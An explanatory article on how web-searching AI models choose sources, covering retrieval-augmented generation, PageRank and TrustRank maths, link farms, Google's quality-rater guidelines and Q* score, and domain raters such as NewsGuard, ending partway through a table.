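# Source reputation signals in AI models that search the web

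## How a model with web search gets its evidence

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a fixed body of text and can answer questions from that training alone. Most chatbots now also search the web, fetching documents and using them to write an answer, often with links. A model that works this way is called a retrieval-augmented model. It receives only a small part of the web, selected partly by reputation signals, which are scores or labels that indicate how far to trust a source before examining its particular claim. Search companies developed many of these signals for human searchers. Some come from the links between websites and some from paid human raters, while outside organisations publish trust scores for domains (entire websites, such as a newspaper's).

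Companies add search to fill gaps left by training. The US District Court for the District of Columbia summarised testimony from engineers and executives about these gaps in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, its September 2025 ruling on remedies for Google's search monopoly. Training data stop at a cutoff date, and retraining takes weeks or months. A model asked about something outside its data may produce a hallucination, a statement that sounds probable but is false. The industry addresses this with grounding, which one witness defined as "anchoring the output of a model on factual information" or on an external database. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a grounding technique in which the system looks up additional material and feeds it to the model with the question. The court noted that people sometimes use "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably.

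Grounding an answer in retrieved documents does not guarantee its accuracy, since the documents can be wrong. A Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answer. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies, then reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search switched off. Searching raised the factuality score for three of the models and lowered it for the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 3.41 to 3.29 out of 5. The small drop means little, because a language model did the scoring and came within one point of human graders only 67 to 77% of the time. The other three models gained half a point or more, which is stronger evidence of a real effect.

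### One question, step by step

Web pages give conflicting answers on whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), which tests whether models can recognise authoritative sources, opens with a version of this question for that reason. *Water after meals*, a page from the large American hospital group Mayo Clinic, gives the conventional medical answer that water causes no problems with digestion and does not thin the digestive fluids. Shonali Sabherwal, a macrobiotic nutritionist, writes in the health pages of an Indian newspaper's website that water dilutes the stomach's acid and enzymes, leading to acid reflux and raised blood sugar.

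The model can use either page as evidence only if it searches the web. Otherwise, it answers from what it learned in training. Anthropic's developer documentation page, *Web search tool*, lists news, prices and other changing information as topics Claude searches for, and established facts and science fundamentals as topics it answers directly. The water question could fit either category. Some models search much more often than others. On the 1,000 prompts that Amani and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In real ChatGPT conversations, questions about travel triggered a search more often than questions about health.

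If it does search, the model writes the query itself, or several queries, as Google describes for Gemini. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The words in a first query came mostly from the conversation, so the user's phrasing matters. A query like "why water with meals is bad" matches Sabherwal's column better than Mayo Clinic's page. Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested this kind of effect on people in the 21 studies of *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They found that prior beliefs shape the terms people search for, and that search algorithms then return results too narrow to shift those beliefs. According to Tulane University, where Leung works, the effect also held for ChatGPT. Urging people to search more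 did little, the university says, but returning broader results regardless of the query helped. People wrote the queries in these experiments, but a model that builds its queries from a user's words may well carry over the same slant.

Rewriting a question can also make a search miss evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared users' original questions with sets of queries generated by six different models. On the 809 questions common to all six, the original wording retrieved 7 to 13 percentage points more of the documents known to contain the needed evidence. Writing each query after reading the previous results worked better. An agent built on the Qwen3.5 model that searched this way found 50.4% of the needed documents, compared with 37.1% for a direct search that returned the same number of pages.

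A query can favour a source before any results arrive, as when an agent adds "Mayo Clinic" to its search. *DeepStress* (2026) gave search agents deliberately worsened results and found that several responded to untrustworthy pages by naming a particular source or domain in their next query, though this finding is exploratory.

The query goes to an index, a stored and searchable record of part of the web. The search cannot return a page that is missing from the index, however good the page is. OpenAI also lets developers restrict a search to up to 100 domains, or block up to 100. Its sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows only five medical and government sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The same filter on the water question would exclude both Sabherwal's column and Mayo Clinic's page.

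A ranker then orders the candidates, partly by how well each page fits the query. Reputation signals traditionally matter most at this stage, because fit alone hardly separates two pages that both address the question directly. One witness told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on how Bing, the company's search engine, ranks its results. Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch, which ranks pages more quickly and roughly than its ordinary search does.

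Search results differ between chatbots. Amani and colleagues analyzed conversations that 613 users donated and found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent only in DeepSeek's results. The researchers could not see inside the search engines, so they could not tell whether the index, the ranker or a block list produced these differences. They also found that few pages reach the chatbots and that the chatbots cite few of those.

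| Chatbot | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 34.1% |

The model may not receive the full text of a page that appears in its search results. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, splits its tool into a search operation, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch operation, which retrieves the stored text of one page. A model using such a tool may decide from the snippet alone not to fetch a page. OpenAI lets developers set how much text from the results the model receives. According to Anthropic, newer Claude models write and run code that filters the results before any of the text enters the context window, the text a model can take in at once.

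The model reads what remains and has to settle the conflict. Yao and colleagues worry that it may side with a lifestyle blog only because the prose is more fluent or persuasive. The worry is reasonable, because Sabherwal's column explains step by step how a glass of water would cause heartburn, while Mayo Clinic opens with a flat denial. The answer also draws on what the model learned in training. Amani and colleagues could not trace at least 15 to 20% of the claims in answers to any retrieved page, and those claims scored lowest for factuality.

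The model finally chooses which pages to cite, the only part of the selection that most users see. OpenAI acknowledges that a model often consults more pages than it cites. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues found support for between 14 and 53% of claims in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. So Sabherwal's column could shape an answer that links only to Mayo Clinic. The cited pages also came from domains that rank higher in Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity, than the search results as a whole. The researchers describe this as a preference for more authoritative sources, which equates popularity with authority.

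### Reliability, authority, reputation and credibility

In *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983), Patrick Wilson, a philosopher and librarian at Berkeley, analyzed what it means to trust a source before checking its claim. He used the term cognitive authority for "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper" (quoted in Blechinger, 2023, *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*). Wilson observed that the last person on earth could still be an expert but not an authority, because a person can only be an authority for someone else. Authority also comes in degrees and is limited to particular subjects, so someone can be an authority on kidneys but not on tax.

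Reliability is how often a source's claims are true, regardless of who believes them. Reputation is what others think of the source. Wilson treated it as one of several grounds for granting authority, along with others such as training and visible results. Credibility is how believable the source seems to a particular reader. Rieh (2009), in *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information*, argues that credibility comes from readers rather than the source, and that they judge it mainly by whether the source seems honest and knowledgeable about the subject.

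The four differ in Sabherwal's column. The newspaper's reputation rests on its news coverage, and her column benefits from it even though good news reporting is not evidence of accuracy about physiology. She may have authority for readers who follow macrobiotic diets but none for a gastroenterologist. The references to enzymes and hydrochloric acid make the column credible to a lay reader, but conventional medicine holds that she is wrong on this claim. That one error does not determine her reliability, which depends on her record over many claims.

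A score for a whole website gives all its pages the same standing, even when they disagree. For example, one low-grade site has both *Why you should not drink water immediately after food*, which warns that water dilutes the digestive juices, and *Drinking More Water While Eating*, which cites Mayo Clinic and calls severe dilution a myth.

Researchers who try to measure authority often measure something else. Yao and colleagues cite Wilson, but they treat authority as an objective property of a source and measure it with PageRank, a score based on the links between websites. For Wilson, a source has authority only in relation to a particular person, so PageRank is closer to a measure of reputation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected academic blog on a narrow subject might score lower than a mainstream news aggregator and still be the better authority on that subject.

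People also disagree about who the authorities are. *Video about drinking water after eating NEEDS CONTEXT* (2023), by the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, at first rated some claims in a TikTok video about drinking water after meals as false. Two weeks later, after a reader asked for a review, VERA Files changed those ratings to "needs context" to take account of Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine, as well as conventional practice. The label changed because of an editorial choice about whose expertise counted. Wilson had described the general problem that rival kinds of expertise claim authority over the same questions.

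### Why trust has to come before checking

Almost no reader can check the water claim from scratch, which would require measuring digestion in people who drank with their meals and people who did not. Rieh points out that people mostly consult texts about things they do not know, so they cannot simply compare a text with their own knowledge. Instead they rely on indirect tests, such as who wrote the text, who published it and whether it sounds plausible. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that it is sometimes rational to defer to experts, who know more than laymen about their field, and refuse to think a matter through for oneself.

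A model answering a question cannot run the experiment itself, and a typical search shows it a few dozen results at most. It can compare pages with one another, but pages that agree may share a source. For example, *Water after meals*, on the website of Koç University Hospital, a Turkish member of Mayo Clinic's care network, is an earlier version of Mayo Clinic's own text. Another health provider reprints Mayo Clinic's current wording. A model that counted pages would find three medical institutions in agreement, even though all three pages use Mayo Clinic's text.

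Some evidence suggests that models answer more accurately when they consider where a page comes from. Yao and colleagues collected 120 yes-or-no questions with ten web pages each and tested five fairly small open models. Given all ten pages, the models answered 51 to 58% correctly, barely better than guessing. When each model first scored the sources by their web addresses alone and kept only the best few pages, accuracy rose to between 63 and 77%. Keeping the pages most relevant to the question usually made the answers worse. The test favours filtering by source, because the researchers picked subjects prone to misinformation and deliberately mixed pages of high and low reputation.

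The choice of sources also matters for alignment, the aim that an AI system should behave as the people it serves would want on reflection. Someone who never drinks with meals may enjoy reading that the habit is healthy, but on reflection would still rather have the right answer.

A reader who cannot judge a claim about digestion usually cannot judge a gastroenterologist either, so deciding whom to trust presents the same difficulty. Wilson's reputation rule offers a way around this, which Rieh paraphrases as trusting those who are trusted by people one already trusts. The rule needs a trusted starting point, and it passes on misplaced trust as easily as deserved trust.

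## Ranking sources by links: PageRank and TrustRank

PageRank, the algorithm Google's search engine launched with, applies a version of this rule to the whole web. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described it in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* in 1998, while they were at Stanford University. They treated a link between web pages as a citation, an idea borrowed from academic publishing, where a paper that many others cite is usually important. PageRank refines simple citation counting in two ways. A link counts for more when it comes from a page that itself ranks highly, and a page divides its influence among all the pages it links to. A page with only one incoming link could still rank well if the link came from the homepage of Yahoo, which then ran a large, hand-compiled directory of websites. Brin and Page reasoned that Yahoo would be unlikely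 to link to a broken or low-quality page.

A source's link authority is its standing based on which sites link to it and how much standing those sites have.

### How PageRank works

The idea sounds circular, since each page's standing depends on the standing of other pages. In practice it gives a set of equations, one for each page *p*, that a computer can solve together:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

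PR(p) is the PageRank of page *p*, and N is the number of pages on the web. The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. L(q) is the number of links on page *q*, so PR(q)/L(q) is the share of *q*'s score that goes to each page it links to. The damping factor d, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85, controls how much of a score passes along links. The first term, (1 − d)/N, gives every page the same small minimum. Brin and Page's version leaves out the division by N, which makes all the scores N times larger but does not change their order.

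Brin and Page explained the formula by imagining a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links and sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. When d is 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. The scores of all pages therefore add up to 1, and the average score is 1/N, where N is the number of pages.

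Suppose the web had only four pages, all about drinking water with meals. A hospital and a medical school link to each other. A newspaper column links to the hospital's page to dispute it. A blog links to both the column and the hospital, and no page links to the blog. The minimum score is 0.15/4, or 0.0375. In the table, H is the hospital's score and M is the medical school's.

| Page | Incoming links | Calculation | PageRank |
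|---|---|---|---|
| Blog | None | 0.0375 | 0.038 |
| Column | Blog | 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.0375/2 | 0.053 |
| Hospital | Blog, column, medical school | 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375/2 + 0.0534 + M) | 0.471 |
| Medical school | Hospital | 0.0375 + 0.85 × H | 0.438 |

The last two rows depend on each other. Substituting the medical school's equation into the hospital's gives H = 0.1307 + 0.7225H, so H = 0.1307/0.2775, or about 0.471. Substituting that value into the medical school's equation gives M.

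The medical school and the column have one incoming link each, but the medical school scores eight times as much because its link comes from the hospital. The column's link raises the hospital's score even though the columnist thinks the hospital is wrong, because the formula doesn't account for why someone made a link. The hospital and the medical school also raise each other's scores through a loop of links, which a spammer can build too. Some of the score that the hospital passes on comes back to it, multiplied by 0.85 in each direction, which gives the 0.7225.

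### The link farm

PageRank gives every page a minimum score, and anyone can create pages. A link farm is a group of pages built to collect these minimum scores and pass them to one target page. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out the most effective design, in which the spammer creates k boosting pages that link only to the target, and the target links only back to them.

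Let T be the target's score and B the score of each boosting page. Each boosting page gets the minimum plus its share of the target's score, and the target gets the minimum plus the scores of all k boosting pages, with damping in both cases:

B = (1 − d)/N + dT/k

T = (1 − d)/N + dkB

Putting the first equation into the second gives T = (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N + d²T. Because 1 − d² equals (1 − d)(1 + d), this simplifies to:

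T = (1 + dk)/(N(1 + d))

With 100 boosting pages and d = 0.85, the target's score T is 86/(1.85N), about 46 times the average page's score, without any honest links. With 1,000 boosting pages, it would be 460 times the average.

Most of this comes from the links back to the boosting pages. If the target linked to unrelated pages instead, it would score only about 13 times the average, because the score it passed on would leave the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, although it can get the same score by linking back to only some of the boosting pages.

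Spammers can gain more by cooperating. If two of them have 100 boosting pages each, they can link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the boosting pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula then gives each target 86 times the average score instead of 46. The total PageRank of the two farms stays the same, but more of it goes to the targets. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that spammers were already using all these techniques widely by 2005.

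Even so, a farm of 100 pages would not raise a page to the highest PageRank scores on the web. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, analyzed 31 million sites from the index of AltaVista, an early search engine. The 86 highest-scoring sites held 5% of all the PageRank, so their average score was about 18,000 times the average for all sites. A spammer would need around 39,000 boosting sites to match that. But a spam page only has to outrank the other pages that fit the same query, and for many queries those have modest scores.

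### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank as a defence. It removes the minimum score that makes link farms work. When the random surfer gets bored, the next jump goes only to a seed, one of a small set of sites that a person has checked and judged to be good. Brin and Page had already suggested limiting the jumps to chosen pages, which they thought could make deliberate manipulation nearly impossible. The formula changes only in its first term:

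TR(p) = (1 − d) · s(p) + d · Σ TR(q)/L(q)

The value s(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if p is a seed, and zero otherwise. All trust therefore starts at the seeds and spreads along links, shrinking at each step. The method relies on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. People who make useful pages have little reason to send readers to pages built to fool search engines.

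The link farm now scores zero. None of its pages is a seed, so the boosting pages have no score to pass to the target, however many of them there are.

A link farm can still raise its target's TrustRank score if one trusted page links to the target. Suppose that link gives the target an amount of trust x, after damping. The target passes this trust to its boosting pages, which pass it back, and each round trip multiplies it by d². The target's score T therefore satisfies T = x + d²T, which gives T = x/(1 − d²). With d at 0.85, the loop multiplies the trust received by about 3.6. The number of boosting pages no longer appears in the formula, so one works as well as 100. TrustRank limits what a spammer can gain by creating pages, but makes links from trusted sites more valuable.

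Spammers can get such links by posting them on the unmoderated message boards of respectable sites, as Gyöngyi and colleagues describe. Others set up a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of software documentation, with hidden links to spam. People link to the documentation in good faith, and the hidden links pass the trust on to the spam.

TrustRank still worked well on the AltaVista data. The researchers sorted the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. They checked 50 sites from each group by hand. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. When the researchers ranked the sites by TrustRank instead and kept the number of sites in each group the same, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

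TrustRank did much less for obscure sites. Over 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero whether they were good or bad. A site can have a low TrustRank simply because no chain of links leads to it from the seeds.

### Who picks the seeds

The choice of seeds determines which pages can score above zero. In the four-page web, if the medical school is the only seed, it and the hospital share all the trust, while the column and the blog get none. If the blog is the only seed, the column scores 0.064. The hospital still comes first, with 0.425, because both of the blog's links lead to it, one directly and one through the column. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), a paper on assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, observes that people shape the definition of trust when they choose the seeds.

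In the original experiment, Gyöngyi judged the sites himself because the team could not find an expert with weeks to spare. He had spent time watching search engine staff identify spam. A program first looked for sites whose chains of links reached many others, since trust spreads furthest from those. Many of the top 25,000 candidates were spammers' copies of a well-known web directory. The team dropped every site that the major directories did not list, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi examined the top 1,250 of these and accepted 178.

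A seed site had to be free of spam, and an identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company, had to control its contents. Gyöngyi and colleagues added the second condition because such sites were less likely to deteriorate soon, a reason that concerns stability rather than accuracy. The condition excludes an independent expert's personal site but allows a company's. Language probably also affected the choice of seeds. When Gyöngyi later judged the 1,000 sites in the test sample, he could not assess 43 of them, mainly East Asian sites without an English translation.

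He was also judging something narrower than ordinary trustworthiness. He counted a site as bad if its makers intended to deceive search engines, and he did not check whether its claims were true, so a columnist who was sincerely wrong about digestion would have passed. Thirteen sites in the sample counted as good even though they had no real content and served only as destinations for banner advertisements.

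### PageRank at Google today

Google says in its guide to its ranking systems that PageRank has evolved a lot since the company's launch and remains part of its core ranking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a court exhibit from the search monopoly case, hints at how it has changed. The notes from this conversation with Hyung-Jin Kim, who started Google's page quality team, describe PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source". PageRank feeds into Google's quality score, a largely fixed measure of a site's trustworthiness.

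Scoring a page by its distance from known good sources is closer to TrustRank than to the 1998 PageRank formula, which gives no page a starting advantage. Google's patent *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2018), which continues a 2006 application, describes a similar method. It gives each link a length and scores a page by the shortest path to it from a set of seed pages. The first claim uses the distance from, for example, the second- or third-closest seed, so being near just one seed is not enough.

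This design would weaken the link farm further. A loop of links never makes a path shorter, so the multiplier of 3.6 disappears. A single link could still help the farm if it came from a page close to several seeds. However, a patent does not prove that a company uses the method, and Google has not published a list of its seeds or explained who chooses them.

Google also uses links to judge whether a page fits a query, which is separate from whether the page can be trusted. Kim listed links as one of three basic signals of fit, along with the words on a page and users' clicks. Links help because, as Brin and Page explained in 1998, the text of a link often describes the page it points to better than the page describes itself.

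Website owners cannot look up their PageRank. Google showed a rounded version, from 0 to 10, in its browser toolbar until 2016. Marketing software firms such as Moz and Ahrefs sell substitutes, often called "domain authority" scores after Moz's product. These firms crawl the web themselves and estimate a site's standing from the links they find. They do not know which links Google ignores or which sites it uses as known good sources, so a site can have a high commercial score and little standing with Google.

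### Whether link standing predicts accuracy

A link is evidence that somebody noticed a page and usually thought it worth visiting. PageRank measures this attention and endorsement. It can track accuracy only to the extent that people prefer to link to accurate pages, and the few studies that have tested whether they do have found conflicting results.

Two small studies of websites about depression found some connection between PageRank and quality. Griffiths and Christensen (2005), in *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, chose 24 sites with a range of toolbar PageRanks and scored each on how many of 20 statements from evidence-based treatment guidelines it reflected. The correlation between PageRank and quality score was 0.59, which means PageRank accounted for about a third of the variation in the quality scores.

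The result depended on which sites the researchers included. Griffiths, Tang and colleagues (2005), in *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites*, repeated the comparison on 30 other sites and found a correlation of only 0.23, which could easily be due to chance. When they left out the six sites with a PageRank of zero, the correlation rose to 0.61, which suggests that some of those six were fairly good. An automated score based on the words used on each site did much better than PageRank, with a correlation of 0.85.

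Both studies may overstate how well PageRank identifies accurate sites. A site lost points for omitting a guideline statement as well as for contradicting it, so large sites had an advantage whether or not they were more accurate. In the first study, sites run by organisations averaged 6.1 points out of 20, and those run by individuals averaged 1.5. Organisations may simply publish more pages and attract more links.

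The largest test found almost no relationship between a website's PageRank and its accuracy. For *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Google researchers used software to extract simple factual statements, such as where a person was born, from more than 2 billion web pages. They estimated how often each website's statements were correct and compared the result with PageRank for 2,000 randomly chosen websites. The two measures were "almost orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated.

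The researchers then looked at the sites where the measures disagreed most. They checked 100 websites with high accuracy scores by hand and confirmed 85 as trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. About half of all the websites scored above 0.8 for accuracy, so a gossip site in the bottom half could still get most of its facts right.

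These findings may differ because the researchers compared different kinds of sites. The depression sites all covered one subject and came from directories compiled by hand, so PageRank could help separate established organisations from hobbyists. Across the whole web, PageRank also reflects how popular a subject is, and celebrity gossip attracts more links than most reference material. The accuracy scores are based on simple facts that software can extract, so they are little help in judging disputed medical claims.

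All three studies are more than ten years old and used earlier versions of PageRank, so they cannot show how well Google's current version predicts accuracy. They are still a reason to be cautious about AuthorityBench's use of PageRank. Link standing is also probably least useful when both competing pages are on prominent websites, as in the water question.

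## Human ratings of pages and domains

Besides analysing links, Google pays quality raters to grade web pages and search results against a written guideline. Other organisations grade whole domains and offer their scores to readers, advertisers and researchers. Two of the best known are NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists score news sites out of 100, and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that labels outlets by political leaning and record of factual accuracy.

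### How Google's raters grade a page

Google kept its rater handbook confidential until repeated leaks led it to publish the text, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). The handbook's September edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), runs to about 180 pages. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reported that Google called it a minor update. A rater receives a page's address, explores the page and its site, and sets a slider to Lowest, Low, Medium, High, Highest or a half step between two grades.

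The rater first identifies the page's purpose. Google treats all helpful purposes as equal, so a joke page can get the same rating as an encyclopedia article. A page gets the Lowest rating if its makers disguise its purpose, or if they built it to make money with almost no attempt to help visitors.

Raters next check for harm. They give the Lowest rating to harmful, untrustworthy and spammy pages, including pages with misleading claims that could hurt people, such as the claim that lemons cure cancer. This applies even if the writer believes the claim or the page belongs to a government or a university.

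The grade for any page that passes these two checks depends on how well it achieves its purpose. The standard is higher for topics that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL, where bad information could seriously affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, music award winners do not, and advice on how often to replace a toothbrush falls in between. A rater who is unsure can ask whether a careful person would look for an expert or be content to ask a friend. The welfare of society includes elections, trust in public institutions and other issues of public interest, so a good deal of political news qualifies.

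The rater then examines the main content for effort, originality and skill. Informational pages should also be accurate, and content on YMYL topics should agree with "well-established expert consensus". Google asks raters to spend a few minutes on the content and to research important claims as far as the task's time limit allows. A rater can catch a false election date in that time but can't settle a medical dispute, so in practice the rater has to find out what experts think and compare the page with that.

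For every task, raters must also research the reputation of the site and, where someone else wrote the content, of the writer. For IBM's website, Google suggests the search "ibm -site:ibm.com", which finds pages about IBM outside the company's own site. Raters look for news articles, Wikipedia entries, reviews and recommendations by experts. If a site's account of itself conflicts with reputable independent sources, raters must believe the independent sources.

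The reputation has to concern the topic of the page. A site might be popular for funny videos but a poor source of financial advice. On YMYL topics, only the opinion of experts in the field counts. Google also tells raters to ignore traffic statistics, which don't show whether a reputation is good or bad. Raters don't mark down a small site because nobody has written about it, whereas TrustRank gives obscure sites lower scores.

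Raters research a site's reputation with Google's own search engine, and their ratings in turn help Google improve that engine. This is a weakness that Google does not discuss, because criticism of a site can lower its grade only if the criticism ranks well enough for a rater to find it.

### Experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust

Google sums up much of this as E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means first-hand involvement with the subject, such as having used the product under review. Expertise is knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means being known as a go-to source. All three support the rater's judgment of trust, which Google defines as the extent to which a page is "accurate, honest, safe, and reliable", but they cannot replace it. Google gives the example of a scam, which is untrustworthy even if its creator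 is an experienced and expert scammer regarded as the authority on running scams.

In Wilson's terms, what Google calls authoritativeness is a form of reputation. What Google calls trust is closer to reliability, but it covers more than whether the content is true. An online shop, for instance, needs a secure payment system and decent customer service to count as trustworthy.

For health and money topics, Google separates personal experience from advice. A forum where patients describe coping with liver cancer treatment can score highly on E-E-A-T without a doctor's involvement. A comparison of the treatments and their survival times should come from experts. Personal accounts must still be safe and consistent with expert consensus.

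One clear fault is enough for a Low grade, because raters do not average all these considerations. A good general reputation cannot make up for a lack of E-E-A-T on the topic.

### Grading the water column

Most raters would probably not give a Lowest rating to Sabherwal's newspaper column, which warns that drinking water with meals dilutes stomach acid. The column easily passes the first check because its purpose is to inform readers about digestion. It contradicts conventional medicine, but Lowest requires a claim that is harmful as well as wrong, and a reader who believes Sabherwal can still drink between meals. A strict rater might worry about someone with diabetes who takes her remarks on blood sugar seriously, since Google asks raters to consider the most vulnerable readers.

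The topic is borderline because people discuss drinking with meals casually, like replacing a toothbrush, while acid reflux and blood sugar are medical matters. The content is clear and shows some effort, but its main claim is mistaken, and Google counts even mild inaccuracies on an informational page as evidence of Low quality.

The newspaper's reputation is of limited help because it comes from news coverage. The rater would have to look up what medical experts think of the paper's health pages and of Sabherwal. She has a relevant occupation, which puts her ahead of the writer in one of Google's examples. That page, about how long flu lasts, is rated Low because nothing shows that its author has medical expertise. Google cites no factual errors in its explanation. Another medical page, on a dental condition called dry socket, is rated Lowest because it gives no information about who wrote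 it or who runs the site. The column has a named author and a known publisher, so it would not get Lowest for that reason.

Low is therefore the best-supported grade, because of the inaccuracy. A rater who saw the topic as casual and the error as trivial could defend Medium. The rater's location might also matter. Google tells raters to set aside their personal beliefs but also to "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale". An Indian rater may know many readers who respect Ayurvedic advice about water, and would then face the same question as VERA Files about whose experts to count.

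Mayo Clinic's page would almost certainly get a higher rating, partly because Google's handbook lets raters infer a website's reliability from the reputation of the hospital behind it. Google notes that Wikipedia describes the Cleveland Clinic, another large American hospital group, as one of the country's top four hospitals, and concludes that users can trust the medical information on its website. The conclusion is plausible, but a hospital ranking is mainly about patient care and can be produced without checking the hospital's web pages.

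### How the grades affect rankings

Google says that no single rating can directly move a page in its search results, because people could never rate the whole web. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, repeated in May 2026 that the rater guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", Search Engine Roundtable reported.

The ratings affect rankings indirectly, first through tests of changes that Google's engineers propose to the search engine. Raters often compare results from the current and proposed versions side by side, and Google uses their ratings to measure how well its systems are working. Besides page quality, raters grade how well each result meets the searcher's needs, on a separate scale from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. An excellent page on kidney disease would be rated Fails to Meet if the search was for football scores.

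Rater labels also help to build the ranking signals themselves. The Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim explained the process in the interview that the U.S. Department of Justice filed as an exhibit. For most signals, Google takes data such as the content of pages, users' clicks and labels from human raters, and performs a regression, which means fitting a formula that predicts one quantity from others. Engineers often use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve such as:

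s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

Here x is something a computer can measure about a page, s(x) is the resulting signal, t is the value of x at which the signal reaches one half, and k sets how steeply the signal rises. Google keeps its real curves secret, so this example uses invented numbers. If x measures originality from 0 to 100, with t = 50 and k = 0.1, a page at 30 gets a signal of 0.12, a page at 50 gets 0.5 and a page at 70 gets 0.88.

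If raters consistently gave good grades to pages above 40 as well, engineers could lower t until the curve matched the grades more closely. The new curve would apply to billions of pages that no rater has seen. One rater's opinion of one column has little effect, but a habit that many raters share could change the ranking of every page with similar features.

Some newer signals come from machine learning models, which learn patterns from examples. One of them, RankEmbed, turns a query and a page into lists of numbers and compares them to estimate how well the page fits the query. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that RankEmbed's two main sources of data are records of past searches and scores from human raters.

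The court described these as scores that Google uses to measure the quality of search results, so they may reflect how well a page met a searcher's needs more than how trustworthy it was. Kim did not specify which kind of label he meant either. There is strong evidence that Google trains its ranking on human judgments, but it does not show how much of that training uses page quality grades.

### Google's site quality score

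Google's own measure of quality is a score called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Kim equated it with "the notion of trustworthiness" and said it was still hugely important. According to the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, the score is "largely static and largely related to the site rather than the query", so a site's score is much the same for a search about digestion as for one about elections.

Google can make exceptions, such as adjusting the score to favour a good technical site over a good general one when a query seems to call for narrow technical information. It has to compute that adjustment when the query arrives, but it can prepare the static part of the score in advance.

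Pandu Nayak, another senior Google engineer, gave a slightly different description of Q* in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), calling it a measure of the quality of a document, Google's word for a web page. The two accounts are compatible if a page's score depends heavily on its site. In that case, Sabherwal's column would benefit from the newspaper's general standing, even though raters following the handbook would judge reputation topic by topic.

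Google created its page quality team around 2008 in response to content farms, businesses that published cheap articles on every subject people searched for. Kim recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands on each topic. Their pages could match a query's words perfectly, so Google needed a way to identify an authoritative source. Nayak said another reason for work on quality was later reports that a search for "did the Holocaust occur" returned a Holocaust denier's page first.

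Apart from PageRank, the inputs to Q* remain mostly secret. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google builds its quality measures largely from sources other than user data, the records of what people search for and click on. The ruling also quotes a lawyer for the plaintiffs, who said in a question to Google's expert witness that most of Google's quality signal "is derived from the webpage itself". The court quoted this to show that the plaintiffs seemed to accept how small a part user data played, not as a finding of its own. The page itself cannot be the only source, because PageRank, which the court called a key quality signal, depends on links from other pages.

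The interviews with Kim and Nayak also warrant some caution. Google's lawyers took part in both while the company was fighting a proposal to make it share search data, and both engineers stressed how easily a competitor could copy Google's signals. Google had less reason to mislead about what Q* measures. The court did not order Google to share its quality measures with competitors.

### How NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate domains

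NewsGuard publishes its criteria and scores, but readers have to pay for full access to the scores. Its analysts and journalists research a news site and mark it on nine criteria. The site gets all the points for a criterion it meets and none for one it fails.

| NewsGuard criterion | Points |
|---|---|
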